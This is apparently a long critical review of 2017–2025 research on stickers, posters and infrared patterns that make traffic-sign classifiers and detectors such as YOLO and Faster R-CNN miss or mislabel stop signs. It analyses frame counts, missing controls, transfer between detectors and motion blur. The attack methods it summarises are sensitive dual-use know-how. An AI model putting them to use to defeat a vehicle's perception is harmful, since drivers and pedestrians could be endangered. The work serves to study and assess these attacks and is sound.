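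So imprecise cropping did more to prevent the attacker's chosen answer than to restore the correct one. For a stop sign, the second pair of figures is arguably more important, since a car that reads "Yield" or "Keep Right" may not stop either. Interpreting those figures requires a control using signs without stickers, because a classifier trained only on neatly framed signs may misread a badly framed one anyway. Some of the 90% and 100% may be such errors. In a car, the crop comes from a detector, whose boxes can be loose, shifted or missing. Random crops imitate loose and shifted boxes but not missing ones.

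### What this settles for classifiers

The press often failed to distinguish a classifier's error from a car's. Engadget's *You can confuse self-driving cars by altering street signs* (2017), for example, told readers that "it doesn't take much to send autonomous cars crashing into each other". Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, was more careful. He pointed out that the work had not yet been peer reviewed, and that the researchers had trained their own network and had not tested any commercial system. He also quoted the researchers' statement, from their own list of questions and answers, that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars".

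The group designed each alteration with full access to the network they then tested it on. They left open whether the same signs would also fool a network whose workings the attacker does not know, and they treated the rest of the car's control system as outside the scope of the work. But they suggested that an attack with high success rates in both static and drive-by tests is likely to succeed in most cases under real driving conditions. They had no evidence for this claim, which would need tests on a system that finds signs by itself and more than a few drives in one parking lot.

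The two videos show that a single printed object, with no adjustment on the way, can keep a classifier wrong through nearly all of a real car's approach in ordinary outdoor light. The classifier consistently gives the label the attacker chose, and the errors last until the car is too close to stop. One success is enough to prove that this can happen, but two recordings are far too few to estimate how often it would happen with other signs, roads, cameras or classifiers.

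The July paper raised the question of whether an alteration could work from most viewing positions. OpenAI's cat and the RP2 stickers showed that it could when a classifier receives the object already framed. The RP2 group then shared data with the Illinois researchers, Lu and colleagues, who found in October 2017 that the altered stop signs did not fool standard detectors.

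## Why did the same videos fool a classifier but not a detector?

In their second paper (October 2017), Lu and colleagues ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 group's photographs and drive-by videos, using the whole scenes without cropping them by hand. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as a real one, but the RP2 classifiers had misclassified most of the sampled frames in their drive-by tests. An attack's per-frame success rate therefore applies to a particular sign and vision system, and another system may recognize the same sign correctly.

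### Detectors on the RP2 recordings

The detectors used their standard settings and training on MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The group first tested them on sample photographs from the RP2 paper, which show four altered stop signs from five positions each, between 5 and 40 feet away. Both detectors found every sign, including the one with LOVE and HATE stickers.

The next test used fairly low-resolution videos from the RP2 group's website. Each detector found the poster and the stickered signs about as well as the true sign. Both did worse when the sign looked small, but YOLO missed it at some sizes where Faster R-CNN still found it, so YOLO starts to find the sign later as the vehicle approaches.

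The RP2 team then supplied the videos at full resolution. YOLO improved, and Faster R-CNN found even small, distant signs accurately. Faster R-CNN is therefore the better test of the attack, because it would have missed a clean sign in far fewer frames.

### Results without numbers

Lu and colleagues report these results in words, video stills and linked videos, without detection rates or frame counts. They write twice that the effects are "so strong that there is no point in significance testing".

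Judging the videos by eye is reasonable for a coarse claim. LISA-CNN had given the attacker's label in 28 of 33 frames, and if the stickers had hidden the sign from YOLO that often, anyone watching the video would have noticed. It is harder to judge by eye whether YOLO detected the altered sign "about as well" as the clean one. Suppose a detector finds the clean sign in 90% of frames and the altered one in 75%. Over the 256 frames of a full approach at 20 mph, it would miss the altered sign in 38 more frames than the clean one. If those 38 frames were consecutive, the car would travel 11 m without a detection, and a viewer might still call the two videos similar.

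A count of detections at each distance, for both the clean and the altered sign, would have helped much more than a significance test, which is of little use when neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The paper also limits its comparison with a clean sign to the web-resolution videos. For the full-resolution videos, it reports how well the detectors found the altered signs but gives no clean control.

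So the videos rule out an effect on these detectors anything like the one on the classifiers. They leave room for a modest one.

### One label or 1,805 boxes

To fool a classifier, an attacker needs one wrong label to score higher than the right one. A detector gives many answers at once. YOLO v2, as Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, describe it, has a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, which makes 1,805 boxes. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to satisfy this condition:

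highest value, over all boxes, of (box confidence × probability of "stop sign") < detection threshold

At YOLO v2's default threshold of 0.25, a single box labelled "stop sign" with a score of 0.3 is enough for a detection, however low the other 1,804 scores are. Most boxes are nowhere near the sign, but several usually overlap it, and the attacker has to make all of those fail. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Attack on Faster R-CNN Object Detector*, also say that attacking a detector is more difficult than attacking a classifier.

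The classifier and the detectors also had different sets of labels. LISA-CNN chose among 17 road signs, and some of its errors were narrow. In the four static photographs where it was least sure of "Speed Limit 45" on the sign with rectangular stickers, that label scored between 0.37 and 0.47, and "Stop" came second at about 0.30. The detectors, like the YOLO in the July test, had no other road sign to confuse a stop sign with, so they could only get it wrong by missing it or calling it something like a kite. Lu and colleagues do not discuss this difference, but it may explain part of their result, separately from the detectors' need to find boxes. They could have checked by giving the hand-cropped frames to a classifier trained on everyday objects.

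### Cropping and the change of view

The Illinois group gave four reasons why the RP2 procedure, in which a person supplied the box, was a poor substitute for a detector.

One explanation is that cropping closely around the sign and resizing the crop to a fixed square removes most of the change in scale and slant during an approach. When every tight crop is resized to 32 pixels, the sign appears about the same size at any distance. A sign turned 60 degrees from the camera looks half as wide as it is tall, but stretching a tight crop back into a square restores its proportions. The RP2 paper does not state how closely the group cropped the signs. Lu and colleagues inferred a tight crop because it would best explain the results.

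Some slant evidently remained after resizing. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that their rectangular stickers looked narrower in resized photos taken from wide angles, so they made the stickers wider.

Lu and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to suspect the cropping. A classifier that does well on test pictures must make few errors on natural images, yet attackers easily find an error close to almost any picture. The errors must therefore form something like thin tubes running through the space of all images. But a sign that fools the network across two viewing angles and a range of distances needs a three-dimensional sheet of errors that matches how the view changes as the camera moves. Training on many views of each object might produce such a sheet, but the group thought the simpler explanation was that cropping had removed most of the change of view.

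This is an interesting puzzle but a weak argument. OpenAI's altered cat image had already kept its false label through changes of scale and rotation, without anyone cropping it back into place. Lu and colleagues knew of the cat and objected that the alteration was plainly visible, which matters for secrecy but is irrelevant to the puzzle. The network's errors also don't have to be neatly arranged everywhere, because the attacker searches a vast number of patterns for one that happens to work across many views.

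Faster R-CNN also undoes some of the change in scale, because it resizes the features inside each proposed box to a fixed grid before labelling them. Three of the Illinois authors suggested in their December 2017 paper that this resizing might itself disrupt an adversarial pattern. The cropping argument therefore applies more fully to YOLO, which processes the whole picture at one size. It is still a good reason not to treat the RP2 drives as proof that the stickers withstand every change of distance a detector would face.

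### Is a 32-pixel picture easier to disturb?

In an accurate crop, nearly every pixel shows part of the sign. Lu and colleagues reasoned that an attacker may need to change fewer pixels to confuse a classifier whose input is only 32 by 32. By their count, each of YOLO's predictions draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many.

But few of those pixels show the sign. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a frame 1,280 pixels wide, a full-size stop sign 20 m away is 13 pixels wide in YOLO's input. It reaches 32 pixels at about 8 m. So for most of the approach, the sign takes up fewer pixels in YOLO's input than in the classifier's, and the additional pixels show trees, sky and road. Any protection they give must come from the surrounding scene, which is the group's fourth argument.

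The argument about input size is the weakest of the four. A larger input does not by itself protect a network either. OpenAI's cat fooled a network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, about 87 times as many pixels as LISA-CNN takes.

### Boxes that shift

A person can crop exactly to the edge of a sign, but detectors of the time drew their boxes loosely. Lu and colleagues explain that placing boxes precisely would require searching many more candidates, each adding another chance of a false detection. The part of the detector that assigns labels therefore has to recognize objects that are slightly off-center in their boxes. An adversarial pattern has to work despite the same shifts, and the group speculated that many would not.

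The closest thing to a direct test is the RP2 group's later experiment with carelessly cropped pictures, most of which the classifiers still got wrong. The experiment had no clean control, but its result doesn't support the idea that small shifts are enough to restore the correct classification.

Larger movements across the whole picture may matter more. If a sign stands 3 m to the side of the same camera's path, it is 14 pixels from the middle of YOLO's 448-pixel picture at 76 m, 52 pixels at 20 m and 105 pixels at 10 m. It passes through three columns of the 7-by-7 grid, and the pattern has to work in each. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, who also wrote the RP2 paper, came to agree. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (December 2017), they wrote that a pattern not designed for changes of position "will likely break when the object moves". The RP2 stickers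 were not designed for such changes, because the sign was in the same place in every cropped picture.

### The surrounding scene

The fourth argument is that a detector can use what surrounds the sign. YOLO's cells draw on features from much of the picture, including pixels outside the box, so a post or a road junction could in principle count as evidence for a stop sign. Cropping the frames by hand removed this context from the classifier's input. Eykholt and colleagues accepted the point in December, and gave context as the likely reason attacks on detectors have to allow for more physical variation.

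Neither group measured how much the surroundings helped the detectors, and Lu and colleagues leave the question open. The RP2 videos show a person holding a stop sign in a mostly empty parking lot, which offers few of the usual clues, yet both detectors found the sign. Context may well protect signs at real junctions, but it probably doesn't explain much of the October result. Running the detectors again with everything around the sign blanked out would have been an easy way to test this.

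### Stickers made for another network

A simpler explanation needs none of the four arguments. Evtimov and colleagues designed each alteration to fool one particular classifier, and designed none to fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. When an alteration made for one network also fools another, researchers call it transfer. The October experiment was a demanding test of transfer because the new networks differed from the old in structure, training pictures, labels and input size, and also had to find the sign.

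The failure is good evidence that these stickers transfer badly, but poor evidence about stickers designed to fool a detector, since Lu and colleagues tested none of those in October. It also cannot show which of the differences kept the detectors from being fooled, because the group changed all of them at once.

When Eykholt and colleagues turned from classifiers to detectors, they found that the range of physical changes they had used in RP2 was "insufficient". They had to add simulated changes in the sign's size, position and perspective. The sceptics were right that a detector is a different target, but the October failure also partly reflected what the group had designed its RP2 stickers to withstand.

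### Where the two sides stood in October 2017

The Illinois group agreed that the altered signs fooled the two classifiers. But it said this did not settle whether anyone could build a physical stop sign that fools a detector, or even whether the stickers would still work at different scales and angles.

The RP2 paper had never claimed to fool a detector. Its stated question was about classifiers, and it left the rest of the car's system out of scope. Three of the Illinois researchers acknowledged this in their December paper, noting that the RP2 paper does not use the word "detector".

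Evtimov and colleagues summarised the July road test as concluding that adversarial examples do not work in the physical world, and presented their own RP2 result as the opposite finding. But both results could be true, because the July test used a detector, while the RP2 test used classifiers with hand-cropped pictures. The October result does count against Evtimov and colleagues' expectation that such attacks would mostly succeed in real driving, at least for a car that relies on a detector like these two.

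The remaining dispute was about a prediction. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical object that fools a detector, and wrote that they "do not claim that detectors are necessarily immune". They thought there were "quite good reasons" why no pattern might survive every change of scale, angle, light and box position, and considered it more likely that a pattern would fool a detector only occasionally, from the right viewpoint. Within about two months, both groups had reported stop signs designed to fool detectors.

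## How were detectors fooled in moving video?

Three of the four sceptical Illinois researchers were the first to fool a detector in moving video. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu and colleagues, December 2017), describes a printed stop sign that Faster R-CNN missed in most frames of their drive-by videos. Later that month, the RP2 group showed a video of a stickered sign that YOLO recognised only from very close. In April 2018, a team from Georgia Tech and Intel presented three printed signs. In their videos, Faster R-CNN recognised an altered sign in one of 1,217 frames.

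The groups used different controls, distances and thresholds, and one probably didn't use a car, so the attackers' apparent steady progress across these results may not be real.

### Averaging the score over filmed approaches

The Illinois group had computed each of its July alterations from a single picture. This time it filmed 22 approaches to real stop signs, took five varied frames from each video and marked the eight corners of the sign in every frame by hand. Software could then lay a trial pattern over each sign at the right size, slant and brightness. The attack looks for the pattern T with the lowest average score:

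average score of T = (1/N) × Σ (highest "stop sign" score in frame i, with T laid over the sign)

The sum runs over N frames, here 60 taken from 12 of the videos. The group kept the other ten videos to decide when to stop the search and to test the result.

Lowering the highest score in each frame makes sense for an attacker, but averaging those scores over frames is less suitable because a lower average doesn't always mean fewer detections. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5. A pattern that scores 0 in nine frames and 0.9 in the tenth averages 0.09, and the detector detects the sign once. A pattern that scores 0.2 in all ten frames has a higher average, but the detector never detects the sign.

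On screen, the attack worked in most frames. Faster R-CNN found the clean signs in all 110 frames, but with patterns laid over them it found the signs in only 1 of 110 frames for the first pattern, 10 of 110 for the second, and 1 of 40 for the third.

The group also altered ten pictures one at a time, with changes too small to notice easily, and Faster R-CNN missed the sign in all ten. When the group halved each picture's resolution and enlarged it again, the detector found all ten signs. The same treatment did little against the patterns computed for many views. It raised detections from 1 to 8 in 110 frames for the first pattern and didn't raise them for the third. Signs also lose resolution with distance, so the experiment supports the explanation the sceptics gave in July for their own failed signs. It also shows that the explanation doesn't extend to coarser patterns.

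### The same patterns on paper

The group printed the three patterns, stuck them to a real stop sign and filmed them while driving by. A clean stop sign stood nearby as a control.

| Pattern | Altered sign detected by Faster R-CNN | Clean sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 frames (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, much more heavily altered | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

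Judging by these totals, the first pattern had no effect in print and the second had hardly any, although both had hidden the sign in at least nine out of ten frames on screen. The group suspected that the camera's sensor, the lighting, the viewing conditions and printing errors caused the difference, but did not test them separately. Only the third pattern clearly worked in print, where the sign was detected half as often as the clean one.

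However, the clean sign was 20 inches across and the altered ones were 30, so it looked only two thirds as tall at the same distance. This made the clean sign harder to detect, so the attack looked weaker than it was.

The background made a bigger difference. The group filmed each pattern against trees and against the sky, and the results differ when its detailed counts are added up separately for each background.

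| Pattern | Altered, against trees | Clean, against trees | Altered, against sky | Clean, against sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58 of 81 (72%) | 80 of 81 (99%) | 62 of 104 (60%) | 29 of 106 (27%) |
| Second | 16 of 37 (43%) | 34 of 37 (92%) | 60 of 122 (49%) | 43 of 122 (35%) |
| Third | 13 of 77 (17%) | 71 of 77 (92%) | 65 of 132 (49%) | 80 of 128 (63%) |

(The second row omits 42 frames against trees for which the group has no clean count. The detailed counts for the first pattern add up to 120 detections, one fewer than the group's total.)

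Against trees, where the control worked, all three patterns lowered the detection rate. For the first pattern, 22 of the 23 misses came from the farthest of the group's three distance bands, so it delayed detection by Faster R-CNN until the car came nearer. The group labels the bands far, medium and near without giving distances, so it is impossible to tell whether a car would have had room to stop.

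Faster R-CNN missed the clean sign against the sky so often that the comparison is nearly useless for the first two patterns. It detected the altered signs more often than the clean one, probably because they were larger. The totals appear to show no effect because they combine these frames with the ones filmed against trees.

The group doesn't explain why the sky caused so much trouble. Part of the reason may be that a camera that adjusts its exposure to a bright sky makes the sign look dark. The conditions also varied a lot between recordings. The group printed each pattern in a darker and a lighter version. In the recordings of the third pattern against the sky, Faster R-CNN found the clean sign in 60 of 67 frames beside the darker print, but in only 20 of 61 beside the lighter one.

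Dividing the altered sign's detection rate by the clean sign's roughly corrects for these differences. By this measure, when the detector would otherwise have found the sign, the third pattern hid it in about 82% of frames against trees and about 21% against the sky. The print was the same in both cases, and an attacker who sticks it to a sign at a junction can't control the background for a vehicle's whole approach.

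### Attack or camouflage?

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) of Georgia Tech and Intel objected to the Illinois result. They wrote that the alteration was very large and that the sign stood out so little from the background that even a person would have trouble seeing it. Lu and his co-authors had themselves suggested that poor contrast with the tree might explain their most successful video.

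The trees alone don't explain the misses, since Faster R-CNN found the clean sign in front of them in 92% of frames. But the clean sign was red. If a stop sign is painted over so heavily that it blends into the leaves, a detector may miss it for the same reason a driver would. The group didn't film a sign covered with an equally strong random pattern, so they couldn't test whether the particular pattern was responsible or any thick coat of the wrong colours would have had the same effect.

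In the same paper, YOLO detected the third sign in 105 of 209 video frames, compared with 78 for Faster R-CNN, the detector the pattern was meant to fool. The paper gives no YOLO counts for unaltered signs, so some of the 104 misses may have nothing to do with the pattern. Across all the results, the choice of detector was the strongest predictor of the attack's success, followed by whether the pattern was on screen or on paper, and then by distance. Distance mattered because it is hard to make a detector miss a nearby stop sign.

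The group also tried a pattern that covered only a small part of the sign, like a sticker. Even on screen, this only sometimes hid distant signs and never hid signs at medium or short range. The paper concludes that these localised attacks fail.

### Stickers that YOLO saw only from very near

Later that December, the RP2 group reported in a note that stickers could fool a detector. Eykholt and colleagues put two rectangular stickers on a real stop sign, took several pictures and a short video, and ran YOLO v2 on them. In the video, YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close. The note includes no frame counts, and the group withheld its algorithm for a later paper.

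Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues reported in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, a blog post of 31 December 2017, that YOLO and Faster R-CNN recognised the adversarial stop sign only from about 3 to 4 feet away, which they noted is too close for a vehicle to react. They wrote that a real autonomous vehicle driving towards such a sign "would not see the STOP", which might lead to a crash at an intersection.

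Chen and colleagues complained that the RP2 group had shown only an indoor video at short range. This is a serious objection to the claim about a real vehicle. The RP2 group had earlier estimated that a car at 20 mph needs about 20 feet to stop, even with no delay. If a video starts 15 feet from the sign, none of its frames show what the car would see while it could still stop. It is dangerous for a detector to miss the sign at 30, 60 and 90 feet and see it only at 3 feet, but the indoor video could hardly show that happening.

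### What carried the camera in 2018?

The RP2 group's full paper (Eykholt et al., 2018) appeared at a security workshop in August 2018. The group tested a full-size poster and a pair of stickers, each in a laboratory and outdoors, and counted the frames in which the detector missed the stop sign.

| | YOLO v2, laboratory | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, laboratory | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
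| Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The group had computed the patterns to fool YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN columns measure transfer. (The group says it ran the same videos through both detectors, yet the totals differ by up to 19 frames, and it doesn't explain why.)

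The outdoor results almost certainly don't come from drive-by tests, though they look as if they do. The researchers mention neither a car nor a camera mount. In the paper's introduction, Eykholt and colleagues list moving vehicles among the settings they leave for future work. In his lecture slides, *Physical Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Evtimov labels the older classifier experiment "Field Test (Drive-By)" but doesn't use that label for the YOLO videos.

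The frame counts also indicate that somebody most likely walked towards the sign with a camera in hand. Every recording began 30 feet from the sign and ended once the sign had left the picture. At 30 frames per second, the YOLO recordings lasted between seven and eight seconds, so the camera moved at about 4 feet per second, a little under 3 mph.

At 30 feet (about 9 m), a full-size sign is already more than 80 pixels tall with the camera in the earlier examples. In a drive from 76 m, seven eighths of the frames come before that point, so the tests don't cover most of an approach. The group estimates that a car at 30 mph needs 45 feet to stop, so the whole recording would take place too close to the sign for that car to stop in time.

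Whether YOLO recognized the sign in time depends on where in those 30 feet the detections occurred. If the camera moved steadily and YOLO found the sign only in the last part of each recording, the laboratory percentages would mean that it first detected the sign at about 4 or 5 feet, which fits the blog post fairly well. Outdoors, it would have detected the poster from about 8 feet and the stickered sign from about 11 feet, still too late for a car at 20 mph. If the detections were instead scattered over the whole distance, YOLO would have had several chances to detect the sign in time, even though the percentages would be the same. As a clue to where the detections occurred, the researchers report that YOLO found the stickered sign very often once the sign was partly out of the picture, presumably because a sticker had already left the view. The poster did not have this weakness, because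 any visible part of it carried some of the pattern.

The outdoor Faster R-CNN results are harder to reconcile with the blog post's claim. The detector found the stickered sign in 202 of 249 frames, and those frames can't all come from the last 3 or 4 feet unless the camera lingered there.

The test also had no control with a clean sign. The success rate is the number of frames without a detection divided by all frames, including those at the end that showed only a piece of the sign. At such short range, a clean sign would probably have been easy to detect for most of the recording, so the missing control matters less here than it would at 60 m. It matters more for the Faster R-CNN columns because the group used that program's default confidence threshold of 80%, so a stop sign found with 70% confidence counted as hidden. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 30% for their version of Faster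 R-CNN and would have counted the same sign as found.

The researchers acknowledged that YOLO recognised the sign in some frames, but argued that a real system would act on a majority of its predictions. In July, the Illinois group had used the idea of a majority vote to argue the opposite, that the car would be protected. Neither group had tested a system that takes such a vote. By the same reasoning, the stickers failed against Faster R-CNN outdoors, because it detected the sign in four frames out of five.

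### A real sign beside each altered one

The ShapeShifter tests came closest to a proper drive-by experiment. Chen and colleagues adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, so that each pattern had to fool the detector in every region it proposed around the sign, over many random sizes, positions and rotations. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white word STOP. One pattern was meant to make the detector classify the sign as a person, another as a sports ball, and a third as anything except a stop sign.

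The researchers set up each printed sign next to a purchased stop sign in a parking lot and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 m) away at 5 to 15 mph. A phone on the windscreen recorded 4K video at 24 frames per second. They ran the detector on every frame without cropping any by hand.

| Intended label | Static photographs in which "stop sign" was not the top label | Frames in the drive | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
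|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 14 of 15 | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 14 of 15 | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Anything else | 11 of 15 | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. The real sign served as a control for distance, light and motion blur because it was in the same picture as the adversarial sign. The attack succeeded in 1,216 of 1,217 frames (99.9%), and no plausible adjustment for the detector's performance on the real sign would change that rate.

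The frame counts also fit the description of the drives. At 24 frames per second, the three videos lasted between 15 and 19 seconds, so the car averaged 7 to 9 mph over the 200 feet. Any time the car spent waiting beside the sign can't have inflated the result much, because the detector hardly ever recognised the sign at any point in the drives.

The detector came close to missing all three signs for entire approaches. The one detection of the "person" sign lasted a twenty-fourth of a second. But there was only one video for each sign. If such signs stayed hidden in just 37% of approaches, three successes in three drives would still happen about one time in twenty. The team also filmed in only one parking lot, and after the Illinois results, a test of the same signs in front of trees and sky would have been useful.

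The static photographs were again a poor guide to the results of the drives. The third sign was the least effective indoors, where the detector recognised it from 25 feet, straight on, with a confidence of 0.91, but it was the most effective on the road. Indoors, the detector mostly classified the sign as a clock. On the road, it classified the sign as a bird in six frames and detected nothing in the rest.

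The attack also controlled the sign's label less reliably than it made the sign disappear. The detector reported a person in 47% of the frames and a sports ball in 36%. This difference matters for the driver because a car that mistakes a stop sign for a person at the roadside may well slow down anyway, while an undetected sign won't cause it to slow down.

### How narrow the success was

Chen and colleagues tested their fifteen photographs of each sign on seven other detectors trained on the same everyday pictures. They counted an attack as failed if the detector found a stop sign with at least 30% confidence, even if another label scored higher. Their own detector never recognised the third sign on the road, but six of the seven others found it in all fifteen photographs, and the seventh found it in twelve. Three of those six were also versions of Faster R-CNN, built on a different image-recognition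 network. The "person" sign transferred better. One detector found it in only one photograph and another in two, but three of the seven found it in at least thirteen.

The RP2 stickers show the same weakness. Outdoors, their success rate fell from 63.5% on YOLO v2 to 18.9% on Faster R-CNN. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses can't rely on any of these signs to work.

The more effective patterns were also more visible. Chen and colleagues made a fainter version of each pattern, and in the static photographs these misled the detector in only 2, 8 and 8 cases out of 15. They did not include the faint versions in their drive-by results. They described the stronger ones as overt and thought a person would probably notice the changes but not be fooled by them. In the Illinois tests, the only print that clearly worked against both backgrounds was also the most heavily altered.

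The RP2 stickers covered less of the sign, but the group still describes its alterations as large enough for people to see. It also found that poor light, long distances and sharp angles could hide a pattern's details, and that the attack failed when only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering remained visible.

### Which claims of 2017 survived?

The October paper's title said that standard detectors "aren't (currently) fooled", a claim the researchers had to give up two months later. They had also expected that a pattern might fool a detector only occasionally, from the right viewpoint. The ShapeShifter drives are strong evidence against this, at least for one version of Faster R-CNN, since the signs stayed hidden from 200 feet away until the car reached them. The hope expressed in July that a majority vote over the frames would correct the errors also fails in those three videos,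 because almost none of the frames were correct.

The claim that small stickers can't fool a detector held up less well than its proponents expected, but it isn't entirely wrong. Stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2 in most frames at short range, both indoors and outdoors. In the best outdoor result for stickers against Faster R-CNN, which the Illinois group had attacked, the detector missed the sign in 18.9% of frames, but there was no control test with a clean sign.

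The sceptics were right that a detector is a harder target than a classifier. All three groups had to simulate more changes of view or accept more conspicuous patterns than early attacks on classifiers did. Alterations too faint to notice still had not fooled a detector from a moving car, and signs made to fool one detector mostly failed to fool others. Lu and his co-authors thought the need for large changes suggested that a detector's search for boxes works as a natural defence. The search does seem to make attacks harder, though it did not prevent them.

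Eykholt and colleagues say that whether a car would have driven through the junction is an important open question. Chen and colleagues add that a real driving system would probably not use a ready-made detector that can recognise sports balls.

YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN are now outdated. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues already noted in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) that YOLO v3 was much better than its predecessors at finding small objects, which include most road signs at braking distance. The percentages from 2017 and 2018 don't show how often a current car would miss an altered sign.

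These results also come from slow approaches. Of the three groups, only Chen and colleagues give a driving speed, and it never exceeded 15 mph. At 45 mph a car covers the same 200 feet in three seconds, so a camera like theirs would record about 73 frames instead of 400, each with more motion blur.

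## Does speed itself weaken the attack?

When a car drives faster, its camera captures fewer frames of the sign, motion blurs the sign more in each frame, and the camera shakes more. The sign also grows in the picture and its angle changes, but this happens at any speed. Three groups have driven the same route at different speeds, up to 30 km/h (19 mph), and found little difference in how often the attack worked. The geometry of these tests may have kept motion blur low.

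### How far the sign moves while the shutter is open

A sign beside the road slides towards the edge of the picture as the car approaches. Its distance from the middle of the picture, in pixels, is the focal length times the sideways offset divided by the distance ahead. Differentiating with respect to time gives the sign's speed across the picture, and multiplying by the exposure time gives the length of the smear:

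sideways blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × sideways offset × speed × exposure time ÷ distance²

The earlier camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If it passes a stop sign 3 m to the side at 45 mph (20.1 m/s) with an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the blur is about 1.5 pixels at 20 m and 6 pixels at 10 m. The sign is 38 pixels tall at 20 m and 76 at 10 m, so the blur grows from 4% of its height to 8%. At 76 m, the blur is only a tenth of a pixel.

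Ten milliseconds is a long exposure for daylight. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* that a car's camera usually needs an exposure of less than 2 milliseconds to avoid motion blur. At night a camera may need a much longer exposure, up to a limit of 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second.

| Exposure | 30 km/h, sign at 20 m | 30 km/h, sign at 10 m | 45 mph, sign at 20 m | 45 mph, sign at 10 m |
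|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.06 pixels | 0.25 pixels | 0.15 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 10 ms | 0.6 pixels | 2.5 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 33 ms | 2.1 pixels | 8.3 pixels | 5 pixels | 20 pixels |

At 10 m, one pixel covers 1 cm of the sign, so a 6-pixel blur mixes colours over 6 cm. That would erase a fine pattern but leave a 20 cm wide sticker mostly intact. An unblurred image taken by the same camera from 60 m, where each pixel covers 6 cm, loses about as much detail. A pattern coarse enough to work at 60 m therefore has a good chance of surviving the blur, although the network may respond differently to a large blurred sign than to a small sharp one.

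### Blur also hides clean signs

A smear of 20 pixels covers a quarter of the sign's width, and a detector may then miss the sign whether or not anyone has altered it. Suppose a detector finds the clean sign in 95% of frames from a slow car and the altered one in 20%. From a fast car at night, it finds them in 60% and 15%. The detector now misses the altered sign in 85% of frames, up from 80%, so the attack seems stronger at speed. But relative to the clean sign, the alteration reduces detections by 75%, down from about 79% in the slow car. Without a clean control at each speed, testers can conclude that the attack has strengthened when it has weakened.

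Blur is also small at the distance where a car must recognise a stop sign to stop in time. The RP2 group's minimum stopping distances imply that a car at 45 mph needs about 31 m to stop. At that distance, a 10-millisecond exposure smears the sign by 0.6 pixels out of 25, or 2.5% of its height. A car at 20 mph can stop in about 6 m, where the same exposure smears the sign by 7 pixels out of 125, or 6%. The faster car gets the sharper picture because it has to recognise the sign from much further away. Any delay before braking increases that distance. Motion blur of this kind is therefore unlikely to protect a car from an altered stop sign, or to be the main reason it misses an unaltered one.

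### Shake and skew

When vibration tilts the camera, the whole picture shifts by the same number of pixels, however far away the sign is. A camera tilting at 10 degrees per second shifts the picture by 1.7 pixels in 10 milliseconds, which is a sixth of the sign's height at 76 m. The car's forward motion causes almost no blur at that distance, so on a rough road, vibration could blur distant frames that would otherwise be sharp.

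Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, allowed for this by including random blur in the simulated views they used to design their signs, to imitate conditions such as camera shake. They did not compare these signs with others designed without blur, so it is unclear how much the blur helped.

Most car cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records the picture row by row, so a sign moving sideways across the picture comes out slanted. Guo and colleagues used a camera that takes 30 microseconds per row. At that rate, if a sign were 10 m away, the example camera would record its bottom 2.3 milliseconds after its top. At 45 mph, the sign would lean by 1.4 pixels over its height of 76 pixels. At 20 m, the lean would be 0.2 pixels. A pattern that tolerates ordinary changes of angle should tolerate this slant too.

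### The same route at two speeds

Zhao and colleagues tested two kinds of attack from a car. One hides a stop sign from a detector, and the other uses a poster to make the detector report a stop sign that isn't there. They put a Huawei nova 3e phone on top of the glove compartment and drove from 25 m away at about 6 and 30 km/h on a sunny day, either straight past the object or turning left at a crossroads.

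*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes a test of an attack that uses infrared light, which people cannot see but some cameras can, to make a pattern appear on the sign in the camera's picture. (Guo and colleagues describe an earlier infrared laser attack, *Invisible Reflections* (2024), as effective only against cameras without an infrared filter.) The researchers fixed a camera to the rear-view mirror and approached the sign from 30 m away at 10 and 30 km/h. For each type of error, they recorded a video for each of ten patterns.

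The first four rows of the table below come from Zhao and colleagues, whose slower speed is 6 km/h, and the other five come from the infrared test, where it is 10 km/h.

| Intended error | Success at the slower speed | Success at 30 km/h | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign missed, straight road | 75% | 72% | −3 |
| Stop sign missed, crossroads | 64% | 60% | −4 |
| False stop sign, straight road | 63% | 76% | +13 |
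| False stop sign, crossroads | 81% | 78% | −3 |
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 99.4% | 98.0% | −1.4 |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 93.7% | 90.0% | −3.7 |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% | −11.8 |
| Any sign read as any other | 84.8% | 84.4% | −0.4 |
| Sign missed | 79.8% | 85.7% | +5.9 |

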